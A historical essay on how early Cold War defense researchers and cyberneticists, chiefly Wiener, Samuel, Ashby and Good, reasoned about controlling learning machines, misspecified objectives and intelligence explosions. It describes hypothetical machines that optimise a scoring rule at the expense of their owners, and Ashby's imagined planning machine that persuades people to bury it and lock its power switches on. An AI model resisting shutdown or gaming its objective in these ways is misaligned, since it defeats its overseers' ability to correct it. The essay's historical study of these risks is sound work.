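# How early Cold War defense institutions and cyberneticists reasoned about autonomous machines and their control

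## The institutions, the people and the surviving records

Between about 1945 and 1965, the United States built the first large military systems in which electronic machines gathered reports from sensors, combined them and helped to steer weapons, while people supervised some of the steps. Engineers, mathematicians, psychologists and strategists argued over what could go wrong. Some worked for the air commands, or for laboratories and think tanks under military contract. Others belonged to the circle around cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, which the MIT mathematician Norbert Wiener named in a 1948 book. Most of the records now open to historians are American. Soviet staffs faced similar problems, but far fewer records of their conclusions are open.

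### The anti-aircraft predictor

Automatic control became a defense question when aircraft grew too fast for gunners to hit by aiming directly at them. *The Ontology of the Enemy* (Najafi and Galison, 2003), an interview with the historian of science Peter Galison, puts the flight of an anti-aircraft shell at up to 20 seconds. A gun aimed at the plane's current position would miss, and if the pilot weaved, so would a gun aimed ahead on the assumption that the plane would fly straight.

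In December 1940 the National Defense Research Committee (NDRC), through which the government paid civilian scientists to develop weapons, gave Wiener a contract for a general theory of prediction. He hired an engineer, Julian Bigelow. Mindell (1996), in *Datum for its Own Annihilation*, a history of control engineering up to 1945, puts the cost of Wiener's two contracts at just over $30,000, less than a third of one percent of what the NDRC spent on fire control for guns. Wiener and Bigelow's first design followed smooth curves well but swung wildly whenever the target turned a corner, and the more accurate they made it on straight stretches, the worse it swung.

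They turned to statistics. From recorded flights they measured how closely a plane's movement in one second went with its movement some seconds earlier. That gave them a set of weights, and the prediction became a weighted sum of the latest eleven readings, taken a second apart:

predicted x(n + 20) = y₀·x(n) + y₁·x(n − 1) + … + y₁₀·x(n − 10)

Here x(n) is one coordinate of the plane's position at second n. Wiener chose the weights y to minimize the average squared distance between predicted and actual positions. The rival "memory-point" method, which was much cruder, extended a line from the plane's position ten seconds earlier through its present one, predicting a position of 3·x(n) − 2·x(n − 10).

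In *Statistical Method of Prediction in Fire Control*, his final report on the contract, Wiener (1942) conceded that the Army's real aim was the largest number of effective hits, not the smallest squared error. He noted that a shell bursting over 100 yards away is as useless as one bursting a mile away. Squared error counts the mile as far worse, but he used it because hits are hard to handle with calculus. He then tried both methods on two flights recorded at Camp Davis in North Carolina, counting any prediction within 40 yards as a hit. On the first flight, the statistical method scored 43 hits and the other method 41. On the second, using weights computed from the first, the statistical method still seemed to have a slightly smaller squared error, but it scored 48 hits to the other method's 53.

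On the second flight, then, the method did slightly better on the measure its designer had given it but did the job worse. Two flights prove little, and Wiener wrote that a sound design would need tens or hundreds. He drew no general warning from the result, though it was an example of the difficulty he would warn about eighteen years later, in his 1960 argument about the purposes people put into machines.

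The predictor's reputation rests on a different test, done in the laboratory. An operator tried to make one spot of light follow another along the wall. Bigelow had built the controls to feel wrong, so that nobody could do the task well. The apparatus predicted the operator's errors well. Mindell reports that George Stibitz of Bell Laboratories, who tried it in July 1942, said it gave him the feeling of "having my mind read". Warren Weaver, who ran the NDRC's gun-control work, wondered whether it was "a useful miracle or a useless miracle". It was useless against aircraft 20 seconds away. Wiener mainly blamed the time a pilot had to change course while the shell was in the air. The NDRC ended the project in January 1943.

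### The gun as a model of control

Most of the vocabulary of the next twenty years can be explained with this gun. Feedback means using information about the result of one action to correct the next. A crew member tracking a plane sees a gap between the crosshairs and the target, turns a handwheel, sees a smaller gap and turns again. In May 1942 E. B. Ferrell of Bell Laboratories described the eye, brain, muscles, handwheel and gears as a single negative feedback loop. The feedback is negative because each correction opposes the error. Ferrell pointed out that badly timed corrections would make the aim jerk back and forth.

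Ferrell was treating the crew and the gun as a human-machine system (then called a "man-machine system"), meaning people and equipment that form one unit with a shared task. In the period's usage, a learning machine changes its own rules of play or action based on its record of past results. Galison describes the predictor as starting each time with an empty record and filling it with one pilot's habits. In the trials on recorded flights, however, people computed the weights and so did part of the learning.

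Command and control covers the people, procedures and equipment through which a commander learns what is happening and directs forces. A single gun hardly needs it, but when there are many guns, and friendly fighters overhead, somebody has to know which planes are hostile, which battery should fire at which target and when everyone must hold fire.

Cybernetics grew out of applying ideas from gunnery to everything else. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces it to a 1943 paper in which Wiener, Bigelow and the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth explained purpose as behavior that keeps reducing the distance between a present state and a goal. By that definition, a homing torpedo has a purpose in the same sense as a sailor. The philosopher Richard Taylor objected in 1950 that the definition excluded nothing, so that even a clock that happened to break down at midnight on New Year's Eve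 would count as purposeful. Wiener and a colleague accepted that even a weighted roulette wheel had a purpose of a sort, but they distinguished it from guided missiles and predictors, which correct themselves.

Historians disagree about how much of the idea of treating people as control mechanisms came from Wiener. Galison sees the decisive moment in Wiener's attempt to model an enemy pilot whom nobody could question or even see. Wiener treated pilot and plane as a single self-correcting device, then saw that the gunner on his own side fitted the same description. Mindell answers with dated papers showing that in May 1941 the MIT engineer Harold Hazen was already urging Weaver to study the human being as a control mechanism. By the time Wiener toured the Army's test sites in late 1942, psychologists at Brown, Harvard, Tufts and elsewhere were doing so under NDRC contracts. Mindell has the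 better evidence on who came first. He also partly explains why Wiener got the credit. The other researchers were bound by secrecy until at least 1945, and many for longer, while Wiener, dropped from the program in 1943, could publish what he liked.

### Who paid whom

After the Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb on August 29, 1949, the gunner's problem of hitting an aircraft became part of the larger problem of defending a continent. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's official history, a committee under the MIT physicist George Valley began meeting the following January and found that a bomber could cross the Arctic at high altitude, then drop below the radar beams for about the last tenth of the trip. Only closely spaced radars would detect it, and a central computer would have to combine their reports fast enough to guide an interception. When Valley telephoned computer manufacturers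 about such a machine, they thought he was a crank.

MIT was already building a suitable computer, Whirlwind, which was intended to run a flight simulator. The Office of Naval Research, the Navy's agency for funding science, had paid for it but was about to drop it. The Air Force then asked MIT for a whole laboratory. MIT's president, James Killian, hesitated and asked for a study first. He also wanted the secret work off the Cambridge campus, because he thought a university should share its results with other scholars. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, the three services signed its charter on July 26, 1951. MIT ran the laboratory for them. The Air Force's chief scientist had guessed that it would need 100 staff and $2 million a year, but during the 1950s it had about 1,800 people and more than $20 million a year. Its main product was SAGE, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, a computerized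 air defense system that entered service in 1958.

SAGE was built for the Air Force's Air Defense Command, which operated the radar stations and fighter planes guarding North America. The Air Force's Strategic Air Command held the long-range nuclear bombers and later the land-based missiles. A machine's mistake had different consequences in each command, because the Air Defense Command existed to detect and stop an attack and the Strategic Air Command existed to deliver one.

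The RAND Corporation supplied the Air Force with analysis. According to RAND's *Our History*, the Army Air Forces created Project RAND in 1946 under a contract with the Douglas Aircraft Company. INFORMS's *RAND Corporation* dates the project's start to December 1945 and says RAND was incorporated as an independent nonprofit on May 14, 1948. According to Philanthropy Roundtable's *RAND Corporation*, a $1 million interest-free loan from the Ford Foundation made the break from Douglas possible. The government still paid for the work. Ware (2008), in *RAND and the Information Evolution*, names the early clients as the Air Force and the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency responsible for nuclear weapons.

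The System Development Corporation came out of RAND. RAND psychologists had set up a laboratory to study air defense crews, and the Air Defense Command liked the training methods that resulted. *The Story of SDD* (Marzocco 1956), an internal history, reports a contract of August 1953 for $1.2 million over fourteen months and a supplementary agreement of July 1956 for $13.2 million, by which time the group was also writing computer programs for SAGE. RAND's managers and trustees thought the SAGE job conflicted with RAND's main purpose, but they took it because the Air Force had no other contractor. In 1957 RAND turned the group into a separate nonprofit company with several RAND officers at its head.

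The University of Illinois opened its classified Control Systems Laboratory on February 1, 1951, according to Grainger College of Engineering's *Celebrating 75 Years of World-Changing Technological Advances*. The Office of Naval Research funded the first months, and a joint contract with the three services followed. The laboratory's Cornfield system, which tracked aircraft from radar returns, was among the first to use a digital computer for complex decisions. The Illinois physicist F. Wheeler Loomis, a leader in the effort, also directed the study that Killian had asked for and became Lincoln Laboratory's first director. The field was small, and nearly everyone in it who studied automatic defense was paid, directly or through a university, by the services that were buying it.

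### Three questions in one argument

People in these institutions, and their critics, often mixed together three questions: what machines might do wrong, who keeps authority over them, and whether scientists should build them. These questions need separate answers, as the example of the gun shows.

Tests can show that a predictor is faulty if it swings wildly at a corner, or if it reduces the squared error but loses hits. Wiener's advice to Weaver in January 1943 concerned authority instead, specifically which choices to take away from a person. He advised against letting an operator choose the memory point during an engagement, because it gave the operator too much freedom of judgment. Even with a perfect predictor, somebody would still have had to decide when to fire, and counting hits could not determine who that should be.

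Whether to build a weapon at all is a separate question. Wiener had no scruples about it during the war, and Mindell found that he had proposed shells full of flammable gas and the fire-bombing of forests and grain crops. After Hiroshima he changed his mind, though the mathematics of prediction was the same, and in a public letter of 1947 he refused to share his work with a missile engineer. Triclot (2006), in *Norbert Wiener's politics and the history of cybernetics*, distinguishes Wiener's statements on the nuclear arms race, made as one of many worried scientists with no special expertise, from those on automatic factories, made as an inventor answerable for his invention. Readers at the time could easily have supposed, wrongly, that his authority on factories extended to the arms race.

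### What survives, and how secrecy shaped it

The NDRC issued Wiener's final report as a confidential document in 64 numbered copies, and the Defense Department did not release it until August 1960. Until then, people who knew the predictor from Wiener's books could not look up how well it had performed. At Illinois, *Suggested Short Term Improvements for a Tactical Air Control System* (Lavatelli, Lazarus and Miller, 1952) had only 25 copies.

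Public essays survive in full, but most of their writers either had no part in the secret projects or left out what they knew from inside. As a result, outsiders such as Wiener have more weight in the printed debate than they had in the laboratories. Published forecasts of intelligent machines have the same weakness, because forecasters could cite only machines that the public was allowed to know about. This may help explain why chess and checkers appear so often.

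Most reports of experiments come from the organizations that ran them and hoped to run more. Marzocco worked for the division whose success he was describing. According to its cover, RAND staff could not quote his history in outside publications. Ware recalls that RAND's clients did not want exposure, so outsiders knew RAND mainly through its unclassified computing work. What RAND published at the time therefore gives too much weight to computing and too little to nuclear planning.

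Staff historians wrote command histories for their own commanders from secret files. These histories cover dates, equipment and orders well but contain little about doubts that never reached headquarters, and the Air Force has released many of them with passages removed. Censors were even stricter with memoranda on how a nuclear weapon might go off by accident or without authority, because an accurate description of the danger could also serve as instructions for causing a detonation. An analyst's recommendation may survive intact while the reasoning or the numbers are missing.

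The open record includes a false alarm only if someone on duty wrote it up and an official later released the report. Every total is therefore a minimum, and a high count for one year may only reflect more careful reporting. Letters survive mostly for people whose papers archivists thought worth keeping. MIT holds Wiener's, including even a June 1942 letter marked "NOT SENT". An engineer who quietly turned down a missile contract probably left no record, so refusal looks rarer, and more confined to famous men, than it may have been.

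American readers learned about Soviet cybernetics largely at second hand. In 1959, a delegation of eight American computer specialists, two of them from RAND, toured the Soviet Union. RAND then received funding to translate Soviet technical literature, and for several years it published a review of Soviet cybernetics. Soviet authorities had at first rejected the subject and then, in Galison's words, raised it "almost to a state philosophy". Most records of what Soviet air defense staffs thought of it are still closed.

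## Wiener's argument about speed and purpose, and Samuel's reply

Wiener's fullest warning about automatic machines began as a lecture to a committee of the American Association for the Advancement of Science in Chicago on December 27, 1959. The association's journal, *Science*, printed an adapted version, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, on May 6, 1960. In it, Wiener (1960) attacked what he saw as the man in the street's belief that machines cannot be original because nothing comes out of them that people have not put in. People who believed this often inferred that a machine's maker could always interrupt it or change its policy, so they dismissed the Victorian novelist Samuel Butler's prediction that machines might take control of mankind.

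Wiener argued that a machine can overcome some of its designers' limitations, which may make it both effective and dangerous. A learning machine will do things its designer did not foresee, and people may understand what it is doing only after it has finished. Until they understand, they do not know when to intervene, even if they can switch it off, so they have to give the machine the right purpose before they start it.

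None of the steps in Wiener's argument requires a machine more intelligent than its maker. Wiener expected the brain to remain superior at some level of reasoning for a long time. His argument requires only a machine that is faster and more precise within a limited range, and such machines already existed. The mathematician I. J. Good, by contrast, based his argument a few years later on a machine that would surpass people at every intellectual task.

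### The checkers program

Wiener took his main evidence from a checkers program by Arthur Samuel, an IBM engineer. According to American Scientist's *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel started work on it in the early 1950s and returned to it several times over the next 20 years.

In tic-tac-toe, a player can examine every possible continuation and so never needs to lose. Checkers has far too many continuations for that, so the program relied on rough signs of a strong position, as good human players do. In *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), Wiener gave sample weights for three such signs: command of the board, mobility and number of pieces.

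merit of a move = 9 × command + 4 × mobility + 4 × pieces

The machine calculates this figure for each legal move and plays the move with the highest. If the weights never change, an opponent who finds a trick that works can keep using it. A learning machine also keeps a record of its games. From time to time it stops playing and calculates which weights would have fitted its wins better than its losses.

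Suppose the weights for command, mobility and material shift from 9, 4 and 4 to 10, 3 and 2. A move that gains one unit of command used to score 9 and now scores 10. A move that gains two units of mobility and one piece used to score 12 and now scores 8. The machine now chooses the first move where it used to choose the second, although no programmer wrote the new weights.

Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of play, checkers-playing machines were markedly better at the game than the people who had programmed them. They were still clumsy at finishing off a beaten opponent, mainly because they used the same strategy on a nearly empty board as on a full one. He concluded that they "most definitely escape from the completely effective control" of their makers.

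The word "escape" overstates what happened with Samuel's checkers program. Samuel could switch it off whenever he liked, and losing a game did him no harm. Learning changed the program's weights but not the aim he had chosen, which was to win under the rules of checkers. The program does show that someone can write every rule of a machine and still not foresee how it will play. Wiener needed other examples to show that people might react too late or choose the wrong aim.

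### Why an off switch may not be enough

Wiener allowed that people might in principle come to understand every element of any machine they built. But this could take them longer than the machine took to run, perhaps years or generations, and by then their criticism of it would be useless. He compared them to a driver who reacts to what he sees only after the car has hit the wall.

Wiener argued that a person needs feedback to use an off switch. He contrasted paralysis, in which a patient cannot move, with locomotor ataxia, in which a patient may have sound muscles and motor nerves but cannot stand up because he gets no signals about the position of his own body. The owner of a machine may be in the ataxic patient's position, with a switch that works but no timely information about when to use it. Wiener also cited the tale of the sorcerer's apprentice, in which a boy sets a broom to carrying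 water and cannot stop it. He pointed out that the boy might have drowned while looking up the spell to stop it in his master's library.

Wiener then imagined an owner who programs his bottle factory for maximum productivity. The factory goes on making bottles that nobody buys, and the owner may be bankrupt before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

This factory needs no learning or intelligence, and it works slowly enough for a person to follow. The owner had six months to stop it. He had no report on his unsold stock, and he had also given the factory the wrong goal, telling it to make bottles when he wanted profit. Researchers now call this a misspecified objective, meaning a goal that differs from what the machine's makers want, so that achieving it does harm. Missing information therefore matters more than speed in this example. The problem is also easy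 to fix, because the owner could send someone to count the bottles in the warehouse every Friday. Wiener's argument is stronger where no such check is available.

Wiener's example was nuclear war, where he thought it quite likely that learning machines would one day program the pushing of the button. A checkers machine can learn from a record of past games, but no such record of nuclear wars exists. Fighting enough of them to create one would probably wipe out humanity, and the weapons would change in the meantime. Engineers would therefore have to train the machine on a war game with rules for scoring a victory. If those rules did not match what the country really wanted, the machine might well find a policy that won on points while sacrificing "every interest we have at heart, even that of national survival".

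All four steps apply here. The machine learns its policy, so nobody has foreseen it. Events may move too fast for anyone to understand and correct them, and scoring points is not the same as surviving. Wiener's own anti-aircraft predictor had a milder form of this last problem, but he could compare its squared error with its hits afterward, at leisure, which nobody could do with a war.

Wiener concluded that if people use a machine they cannot efficiently interfere with once it has started, they had better be sure that its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of ...". AI safety researchers still quote this sentence. Wiener illustrated the point with W. W. Jacobs's horror story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes on a talisman for £200. Soon afterward, an official from the factory where his son works brings him the money as consolation for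 the son's death in the machinery.

### The clever slave and the slow scientist

Wiener also compared the control of machines to slavery. He wrote that slavery is bad because it is cruel, but that it is also self-contradictory, because a master wants a slave who is both intelligent enough to be useful and completely obedient, and complete intelligence is incompatible with complete obedience. He suggested that a clever Greek philosopher enslaved by a less intelligent Roman must often have dominated his master. He thought that as machines became more capable, Butler's catastrophe of machines dominating people would come nearer.

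Wiener's comparison of a machine to a slave supports two different claims. One is that a machine, like a slave, may work against its master to serve its own interests, though Wiener gave no reason to think that a machine would have any. The other, weaker claim is that a machine can dominate its master simply because he has come to depend on judgments he cannot check, which could happen even if the machine wanted nothing. Only the weaker claim fits the rest of the paper.

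Wiener named the difference in speed between people and machines as one of the chief causes of danger. He then argued more generally that two controllers working together on very different time scales will have trouble, whichever is faster. His paper closes with a case in which the person is the faster partner and science the slower. Science develops so slowly that 50 years of it are like a day in one person's life, and an individual scientist sees only a small part of what the work leads to. Wiener accepted that incomplete knowledge is better than none, but he denied that this always justifies using new powers as fast as possible. His rule about choosing the right purpose beforehand is little help here, since no single person sets the purpose of science. He could only ask scientists to use their imagination and keep re-examining where their work was going.

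### Lost jobs and concentrated power

Wiener had been warning about two other dangers for more than ten years, one of which was mass unemployment. On August 13, 1949, he wrote to Walter Reuther, president of the United Automobile Workers, in a letter later posted online as *Father of Cybernetics Norbert Wiener's Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther* (1949). A leading industrial corporation had asked him whether it should start making automatic controls. Wiener told Reuther that he would have advised the company to build a small, cheap, fast computer, feed it readings from photoelectric cells and thermometers, and let it turn the shafts that drive other machinery. Sensors on those shafts would report back to the computer. This applied the gunner's feedback loop to a factory, and Wiener had no doubt that it would lead to an automobile assembly line without workers.

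Wiener expected a critical situation within ten to twenty years, or large-scale unemployment within two years if a war forced industry to replace the men it lost to the armed services. He had turned the company down, but he told Reuther this would only delay matters, because other people would soon have the same ideas. He suggested that the union might help produce the machines and use the profits to benefit labor. He would also support suppressing the ideas if Reuther preferred that, and he wanted no payment either way.

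A year later Wiener predicted that intelligent machines would cause unemployment so severe that the depression of the 1930s would "seem a pleasant joke". According to IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2015), people at the time thought this was overblown. Reuther, however, came to treat automation as a problem for bargaining and later for government. As The American Interest's *Lessons from the First Automation Crisis* (2020) recounts, he pushed employers for a guaranteed annual wage, which would give them less reason to replace workers with machines. As manufacturing jobs kept disappearing, he put more emphasis on federal job training and aid for distressed communities.

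The factory without employees did not appear as soon as Wiener had predicted. A 1960s essay in The New York Review of Books cited a Labor Department study of the country's 36 largest industries, which together accounted for almost half of civilian jobs. The department saw no likelihood of computerization in 16 of them over the next decade, and in six more it expected computers only in the offices. Computers might control production in the other 14, but eight of those, such as petroleum refining, were already highly mechanized. The study was also a forecast, but it examined industries one by one, which Wiener had not done.

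The other danger was political. A Dominican friar, Father Dubarle, reviewed *Cybernetics* in *Le Monde* on December 28, 1948, a few weeks after the book came out, under a headline about a coming "machine for governing" (Triclot 2010, *La machine à gouverner*). In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), Wiener was less afraid of machines that ruled by themselves than of rulers who used machines to control populations. He protested against organizations in which all orders come from above and none return, an ideal he ascribed to many "Fascists, Strong Men in Business, and Government". Such an organization has no feedback from the people it governs. Steve Heims, who introduced a 1989 reprint, found the revised 1954 edition more philosophical and less political, and missed the bluntness of the original.

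In the same book, Wiener complained that industrialists always insisted on leaving a new industrial technique to whoever wished to invest in it. He also repeated a warning from his letter to Reuther that workers who compete with slaves must accept the conditions of slaves.

The rule of 1960 does not cover these dangers. The owner of the bottle factory suffers because his machine does something he did not want. But when an employer dismisses a workforce or a ruler keeps watch on a population, the machine may do exactly what he wants while other people bear the harm, and stating his purpose more carefully does not make them safer.

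### Samuel's reply

Samuel, on whose program Wiener had built much of his case, replied in *Science* on September 16, 1960. His main argument, reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, defends the belief that Wiener had set out to refute. Samuel wrote that a machine is not a genie, does not work by magic and has no will. Apart from an occasional malfunction, he argued, nothing comes out of it that has not gone in. The intentions it seems to have are those of its programmer, who has either stated them in advance or written the rules by which the machine derives "subsidiary intentions" from them.

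This account fits the checkers program well. Samuel gave it the intention to win. If it later favored command over mobility, that was a subsidiary intention it reached by a procedure he had also written. He argued that a machine can do nothing until someone has told it how to proceed, and that anyone who thinks otherwise must either believe in magic or believe that human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

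Samuel's reply succeeds against part of Wiener's paper. If a machine has no interests, it cannot rebel as a slave might, and the talk of Butler's catastrophe loses much of its support. Wiener had also invited the remark about genies, because one of his tales of supposedly literal-minded magic, from the *Arabian Nights*, features a genie with a will and a grudge, who has vowed to kill whoever frees him. But Wiener's argument about purpose needs only tales like those of the apprentice's broom and the monkey's paw, which simply carry out their instructions.

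Samuel's reply does not refute Wiener's argument, and even strengthens it. The bottle factory also carries out an intention that its owner specified in advance, and because it has no will or judgment of its own, it cannot notice that the instruction was foolish. Samuel's passage shows who is responsible for what a machine does. To show that the machine is safe, he would also have to show that whoever writes the rules can tell what they will lead to, and in time to change them. His losses to his own checkers program are evidence that the person who writes the rules cannot always tell. Whether there is enough time depends on the machine and what it controls, which a general argument about will cannot settle.

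Wiener and Samuel did disagree about will. Samuel presented it as absurd to think that people are as mechanical as machines. Wiener, who had attributed a purpose to a homing torpedo, came closer to that view than most scientists did. But his worry about the bottle factory doesn't depend on it.

### Blaming the owner in *God and Golem, Inc.*

Wiener responded to the objection in *God and Golem, Inc.* He agreed that in one sense the designer has built in all of a machine's unexpected intelligence. But he argued that the designer need not have foreseen each of its new habits, because if Samuel had foreseen them, he would have had no trouble winning. This does not quite follow, since a person can know a machine's method completely and still lose because it calculates faster and makes fewer mistakes.

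Wiener also conceded that Samuel, by his own account, had not been a checkers expert and could beat his program after a little more instruction and practice. Wiener insisted only that the machine had regularly won for a period, and that it had learned to win in much the same way as a person does.

Wiener puts less weight on speed in the book than in the 1960 paper, and more on the motives of the people who use machines. By then he no longer had to persuade engineers that feedback mattered, and in a preface to a new edition of *Cybernetics* he had worried that the work might now seem trite. He now criticized the "gadget worshiper", who admires machines because they are free of human limitations and never talk back. Wiener suspected that such people also wanted to avoid responsibility. He expected the official who pushed the button in an atomic war to ease his conscience by leaving the decision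 to a device he did not fully understand, much as some members of a firing squad are given blank cartridges so that no one has to know who fired a fatal shot.

Motives also affect how people score a war game. Nobody had experienced a war in which both sides used atomic weapons, so estimates of the damage were guesses. Wiener pointed out that people who guessed low could present themselves as patriots, while generals and missile companies had jobs and markets to protect. Many people would therefore be tempted to leave the full consequences out of the score. In 1960 he had presented the bad scoring rule as a possible mistake, and now he gave reasons to expect it.

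Wiener also thought that "failsafe" devices, which make a machine fail harmlessly, might be necessary but were not a sufficient precaution. Such a device might make a pump break down by emptying itself instead of exploding. He considered these devices useful against a danger that engineers already understood, but of very little value against one that nobody had recognized.

His main remedy was to keep people involved in the process, because people usually get what they want by checking their progress and turning back when something looks wrong. Wiener would have hated to be the first to ride in a car steered by photoelectric cells, unless it had a handle he could use to take over before it hit a tree. For more difficult work, such as translation, where no set of rules can define a good result, he wanted an expert to act as a critic. Even if one machine translated an English text into Danish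 and a second translated it back, a person who knew English would still have to judge whether the result matched the original. Wiener proposed that a human translator should teach the machine as a teacher sets exercises, and choose among several versions of each sentence instead of correcting a finished text. He wanted doctors to keep a similar role in medical diagnosis, because a machine with a closed, permanent policy would sooner or later cause many deaths.

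This improves on Wiener's 1960 advice, which was mostly to get the purpose right at the start, because a critic can reject a bad result without being able to define a good one. But this remedy fails for nuclear war by Wiener's own account, because the critic has to be an expert and there are no experts in atomic warfare. In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interview published in U.S. News & World Report on February 24, 1964, he proposed computers that would show what would happen if someone pushed the button in various circumstances, and above all when not to push it. Such a computer would leave the decision to people, but its predictions would rest on the same guesses about damage that he distrusted in the war games.

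In the interview, Wiener said the essential danger was "intellectual laziness". If people let machines become smarter than they were, he said, the result would be suicide rather than assassination. He thought people were using computers intelligently in ten percent of cases. He still expected machines to take many more jobs, but he now responded with a moral argument. He said a person's labor was no longer worth enough on the market, so society would have to stop valuing people by the jobs they did.

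### Samuel's later verdict

Samuel did not change his mind. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) wrote that the field was neither a myth nor a threat to man, and concluded that it promised to reduce technological unemployment. Nearly twenty years later, in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) praised as level-headed an early paper by Wiener on automatic machinery, which he dated to 1952. Wiener had written in that paper that machines threatened humanity not with a will of their own but with "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings". Samuel wrote that Wiener later developed "an almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation, and died too early to see that his fears were "largely unjustified".

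Samuel's chronology is doubtful. Wiener had predicted disastrous unemployment to Reuther in 1949, three years before the supposedly calm paper. The sentence about stupidities and shortcomings is also close to Wiener's main argument in 1960, that the trouble comes from what people ask for. Samuel had a better case on jobs. By 1981 computers had done a great deal of good, mostly in storing and processing information, and the automatic factory was still not fully realized.

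Samuel also undercut his own reassurance. He explained that Wiener had stayed calm in 1952 partly because he thought computers would always be severely limited compared with the brain. Since then, computers had become faster, cheaper and more reliable than anyone could have foreseen, and engineers were about to put a million circuit elements on a chip one centimeter square. Samuel saw that this reason for calm had disappeared, but he regarded Wiener's later alarm as an obsession.

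The lack of a disaster by 1981 counts against Wiener's predictions about jobs, because he had attached dates to them. It counts much less against his sentence about purpose, which is only advice for people who use a machine they cannot stop in time. Anyone can test the reasoning behind that advice with a pencil and a checkers board. It holds whether or not an air force owns such a machine, so it cannot show that one does. In 1960 Wiener wrote that automata without learning were "probably already in use" for push-button war. In *God and Golem, Inc.* he said he knew nothing to contradict the assumption that Russia and the United States were toying with learning machines to decide when to push the button. By then he had been outside secret weapons research for some twenty years, so his having heard nothing to the contrary was hardly evidence. Samuel's argument about will did not help answer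 this question either. Someone had to study the crews and the equipment to find out how many minutes an officer on duty would have in which to notice a mistake, and what he would see on his screen during that time.

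## Forecasts of machines that would outthink their makers

Wiener's rule about purpose applied even to machines much less intelligent than their users. Other scientists, several of them in defense research, asked what would happen once a machine could think better than the people who built it, and some predicted when that would happen. Few saw danger in the machine itself. The two who explained the danger most clearly, W. Ross Ashby and I. J. Good, were both British.

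### Ashby's selfish machine

Ashby was a psychiatrist who directed research at Barnwood House, a hospital in Gloucester. His article *Design for a Brain*, published in *Electronic Engineering* in December 1948, described the homeostat, a device he had built from four connected electrical units. Each unit had a needle that was supposed to stay near the middle of its range. When a disturbance pushed a needle too far, the unit switched to new connections at random, and it kept switching until the needles settled. Ashby had not specified in advance which connections would restore the balance.

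Ashby thought that a much larger machine that adapted in the same way, by keeping its own variables within limits, might handle problems too complex for people. He named selfishness as perhaps its most serious danger. Because it adapted this way, it would judge an action by the effect on itself. People would at first train it to benefit them, but Ashby expected a machine that really developed its own powers to recover from this training. He imagined a whole society that had come to depend on a planning machine. The machine would suggest that people bury it deep underground for safety and lock its power switches in the "on" position, and they would find each suggestion reasonable. He proposed building the machine to find out how this would end.

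In Wiener's later bottle factory example, the owner suffers because the machine pursues the goal he gave it. The goal of Ashby's machine comes from the way it adapts, so nobody has to state it. This would be a partial answer to Samuel's point that machines have no will, since a homeostat has no will either and still acts to protect its own balance. But the homeostat of 1948 did nothing to protect its power supply. It would have had to predict that losing power would upset its needles and work out how to prevent the loss, and Ashby had no machine that could do either.

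### Good's intelligence explosion

Good, a statistician, spent most of his early career in secret government work. He broke German codes at Bletchley Park with Alan Turing during the war, worked for Britain's signals intelligence agency from 1948 to 1959, and then moved to the Admiralty Research Laboratory. From 1962 to 1964 he worked at the Institute for Defense Analyses in Princeton, an American government contractor.

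In a 1959 lecture at IBM, Good argued that once a machine was good enough, people could have it design a better one, and an "explosion" would follow. He returned to the subject in 1962 in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, and gave the best-known version of the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. He reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design better ones still, and human intelligence would be left far behind.

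Good wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" occur, but his definition guarantees only that the first machine is better than people at designing machines. Whether progress is then explosive depends on how hard each further improvement is. If every machine designs a successor 10 percent more capable than itself, then after 50 generations the machines are about 117 times as capable as the first. If instead the first improvement adds 10 percent of the original machine's ability, the next 5 percent, the next 2.5 percent, and so on, the total gain never reaches 20 percent, however many generations follow.

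Good called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. He remarked that people seldom made this point outside science fiction. The condition is odd because it relies on the machine for advice about controlling it, and an owner could trust that advice only if the machine was already safe. In the 1959 lecture, Good had instead said that the outcome might be a utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. Wiener told the committee in Chicago something similar the same year.

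Good also thought in 1959 that a mechanical brain might be of little use until it was near a critical size. If so, there would be only a short time between having no very good machine and having many extremely good ones. He favored simulating intelligence on ordinary computers because this might lengthen the transition and give people time to adapt. He nevertheless began his 1965 paper by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, and he thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century.

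### Armer, Licklider and von Neumann

Paul Armer, who ran RAND's computing work, was more worried that hostility would hold up the research. In his 1960 paper *Attitudes Toward Intelligent Machines* (P-2114), he proposed treating intelligence as a continuum with many dimensions, so that a machine might exceed people in speed of calculation and fall far below them in something else. On this view, asking whether a machine is intelligent, yes or no, makes little sense. He answered the objection that a machine can do only what it is told by pointing to programs that learn. He wanted skeptics to tolerate research into whether machines could think, even if they remained unconvinced.

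Armer and Wiener both used learning programs to rebut the popular belief that a machine can do only what its programmer foresaw. Armer did so to argue for funding research on such machines, while Wiener was urging caution about them.

He also had firsthand knowledge of the Soviet competition, because he and his colleague Willis Ware were RAND's two members of the 1959 delegation to the Soviet Union. According to *RAND and the Information Evolution*, RAND volunteered to assemble the delegation's report and published it as *Soviet Computer Technology*. RAND also published a regular bulletin on the subject, first titled *Soviet Cybernetics: Recent News Items*. American specialists could learn from these publications what Soviet engineers were building and what Soviet authors wrote, but not what Soviet commanders planned to do with the machines.

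The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider expected people and computers to work as partners for a time. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), he reported that a study group on the Air Force's future research had estimated that machines alone would not do much thinking or problem solving of military importance before 1980. Licklider reckoned that this left about five years to develop a close partnership and 15 years to use it, although he added that the 15 might be 10 or 500. He was willing to concede that machines would dominate thinking in the distant future. He wanted the partnership because it would be useful and exciting in the meantime, and he did not present it as a safeguard.

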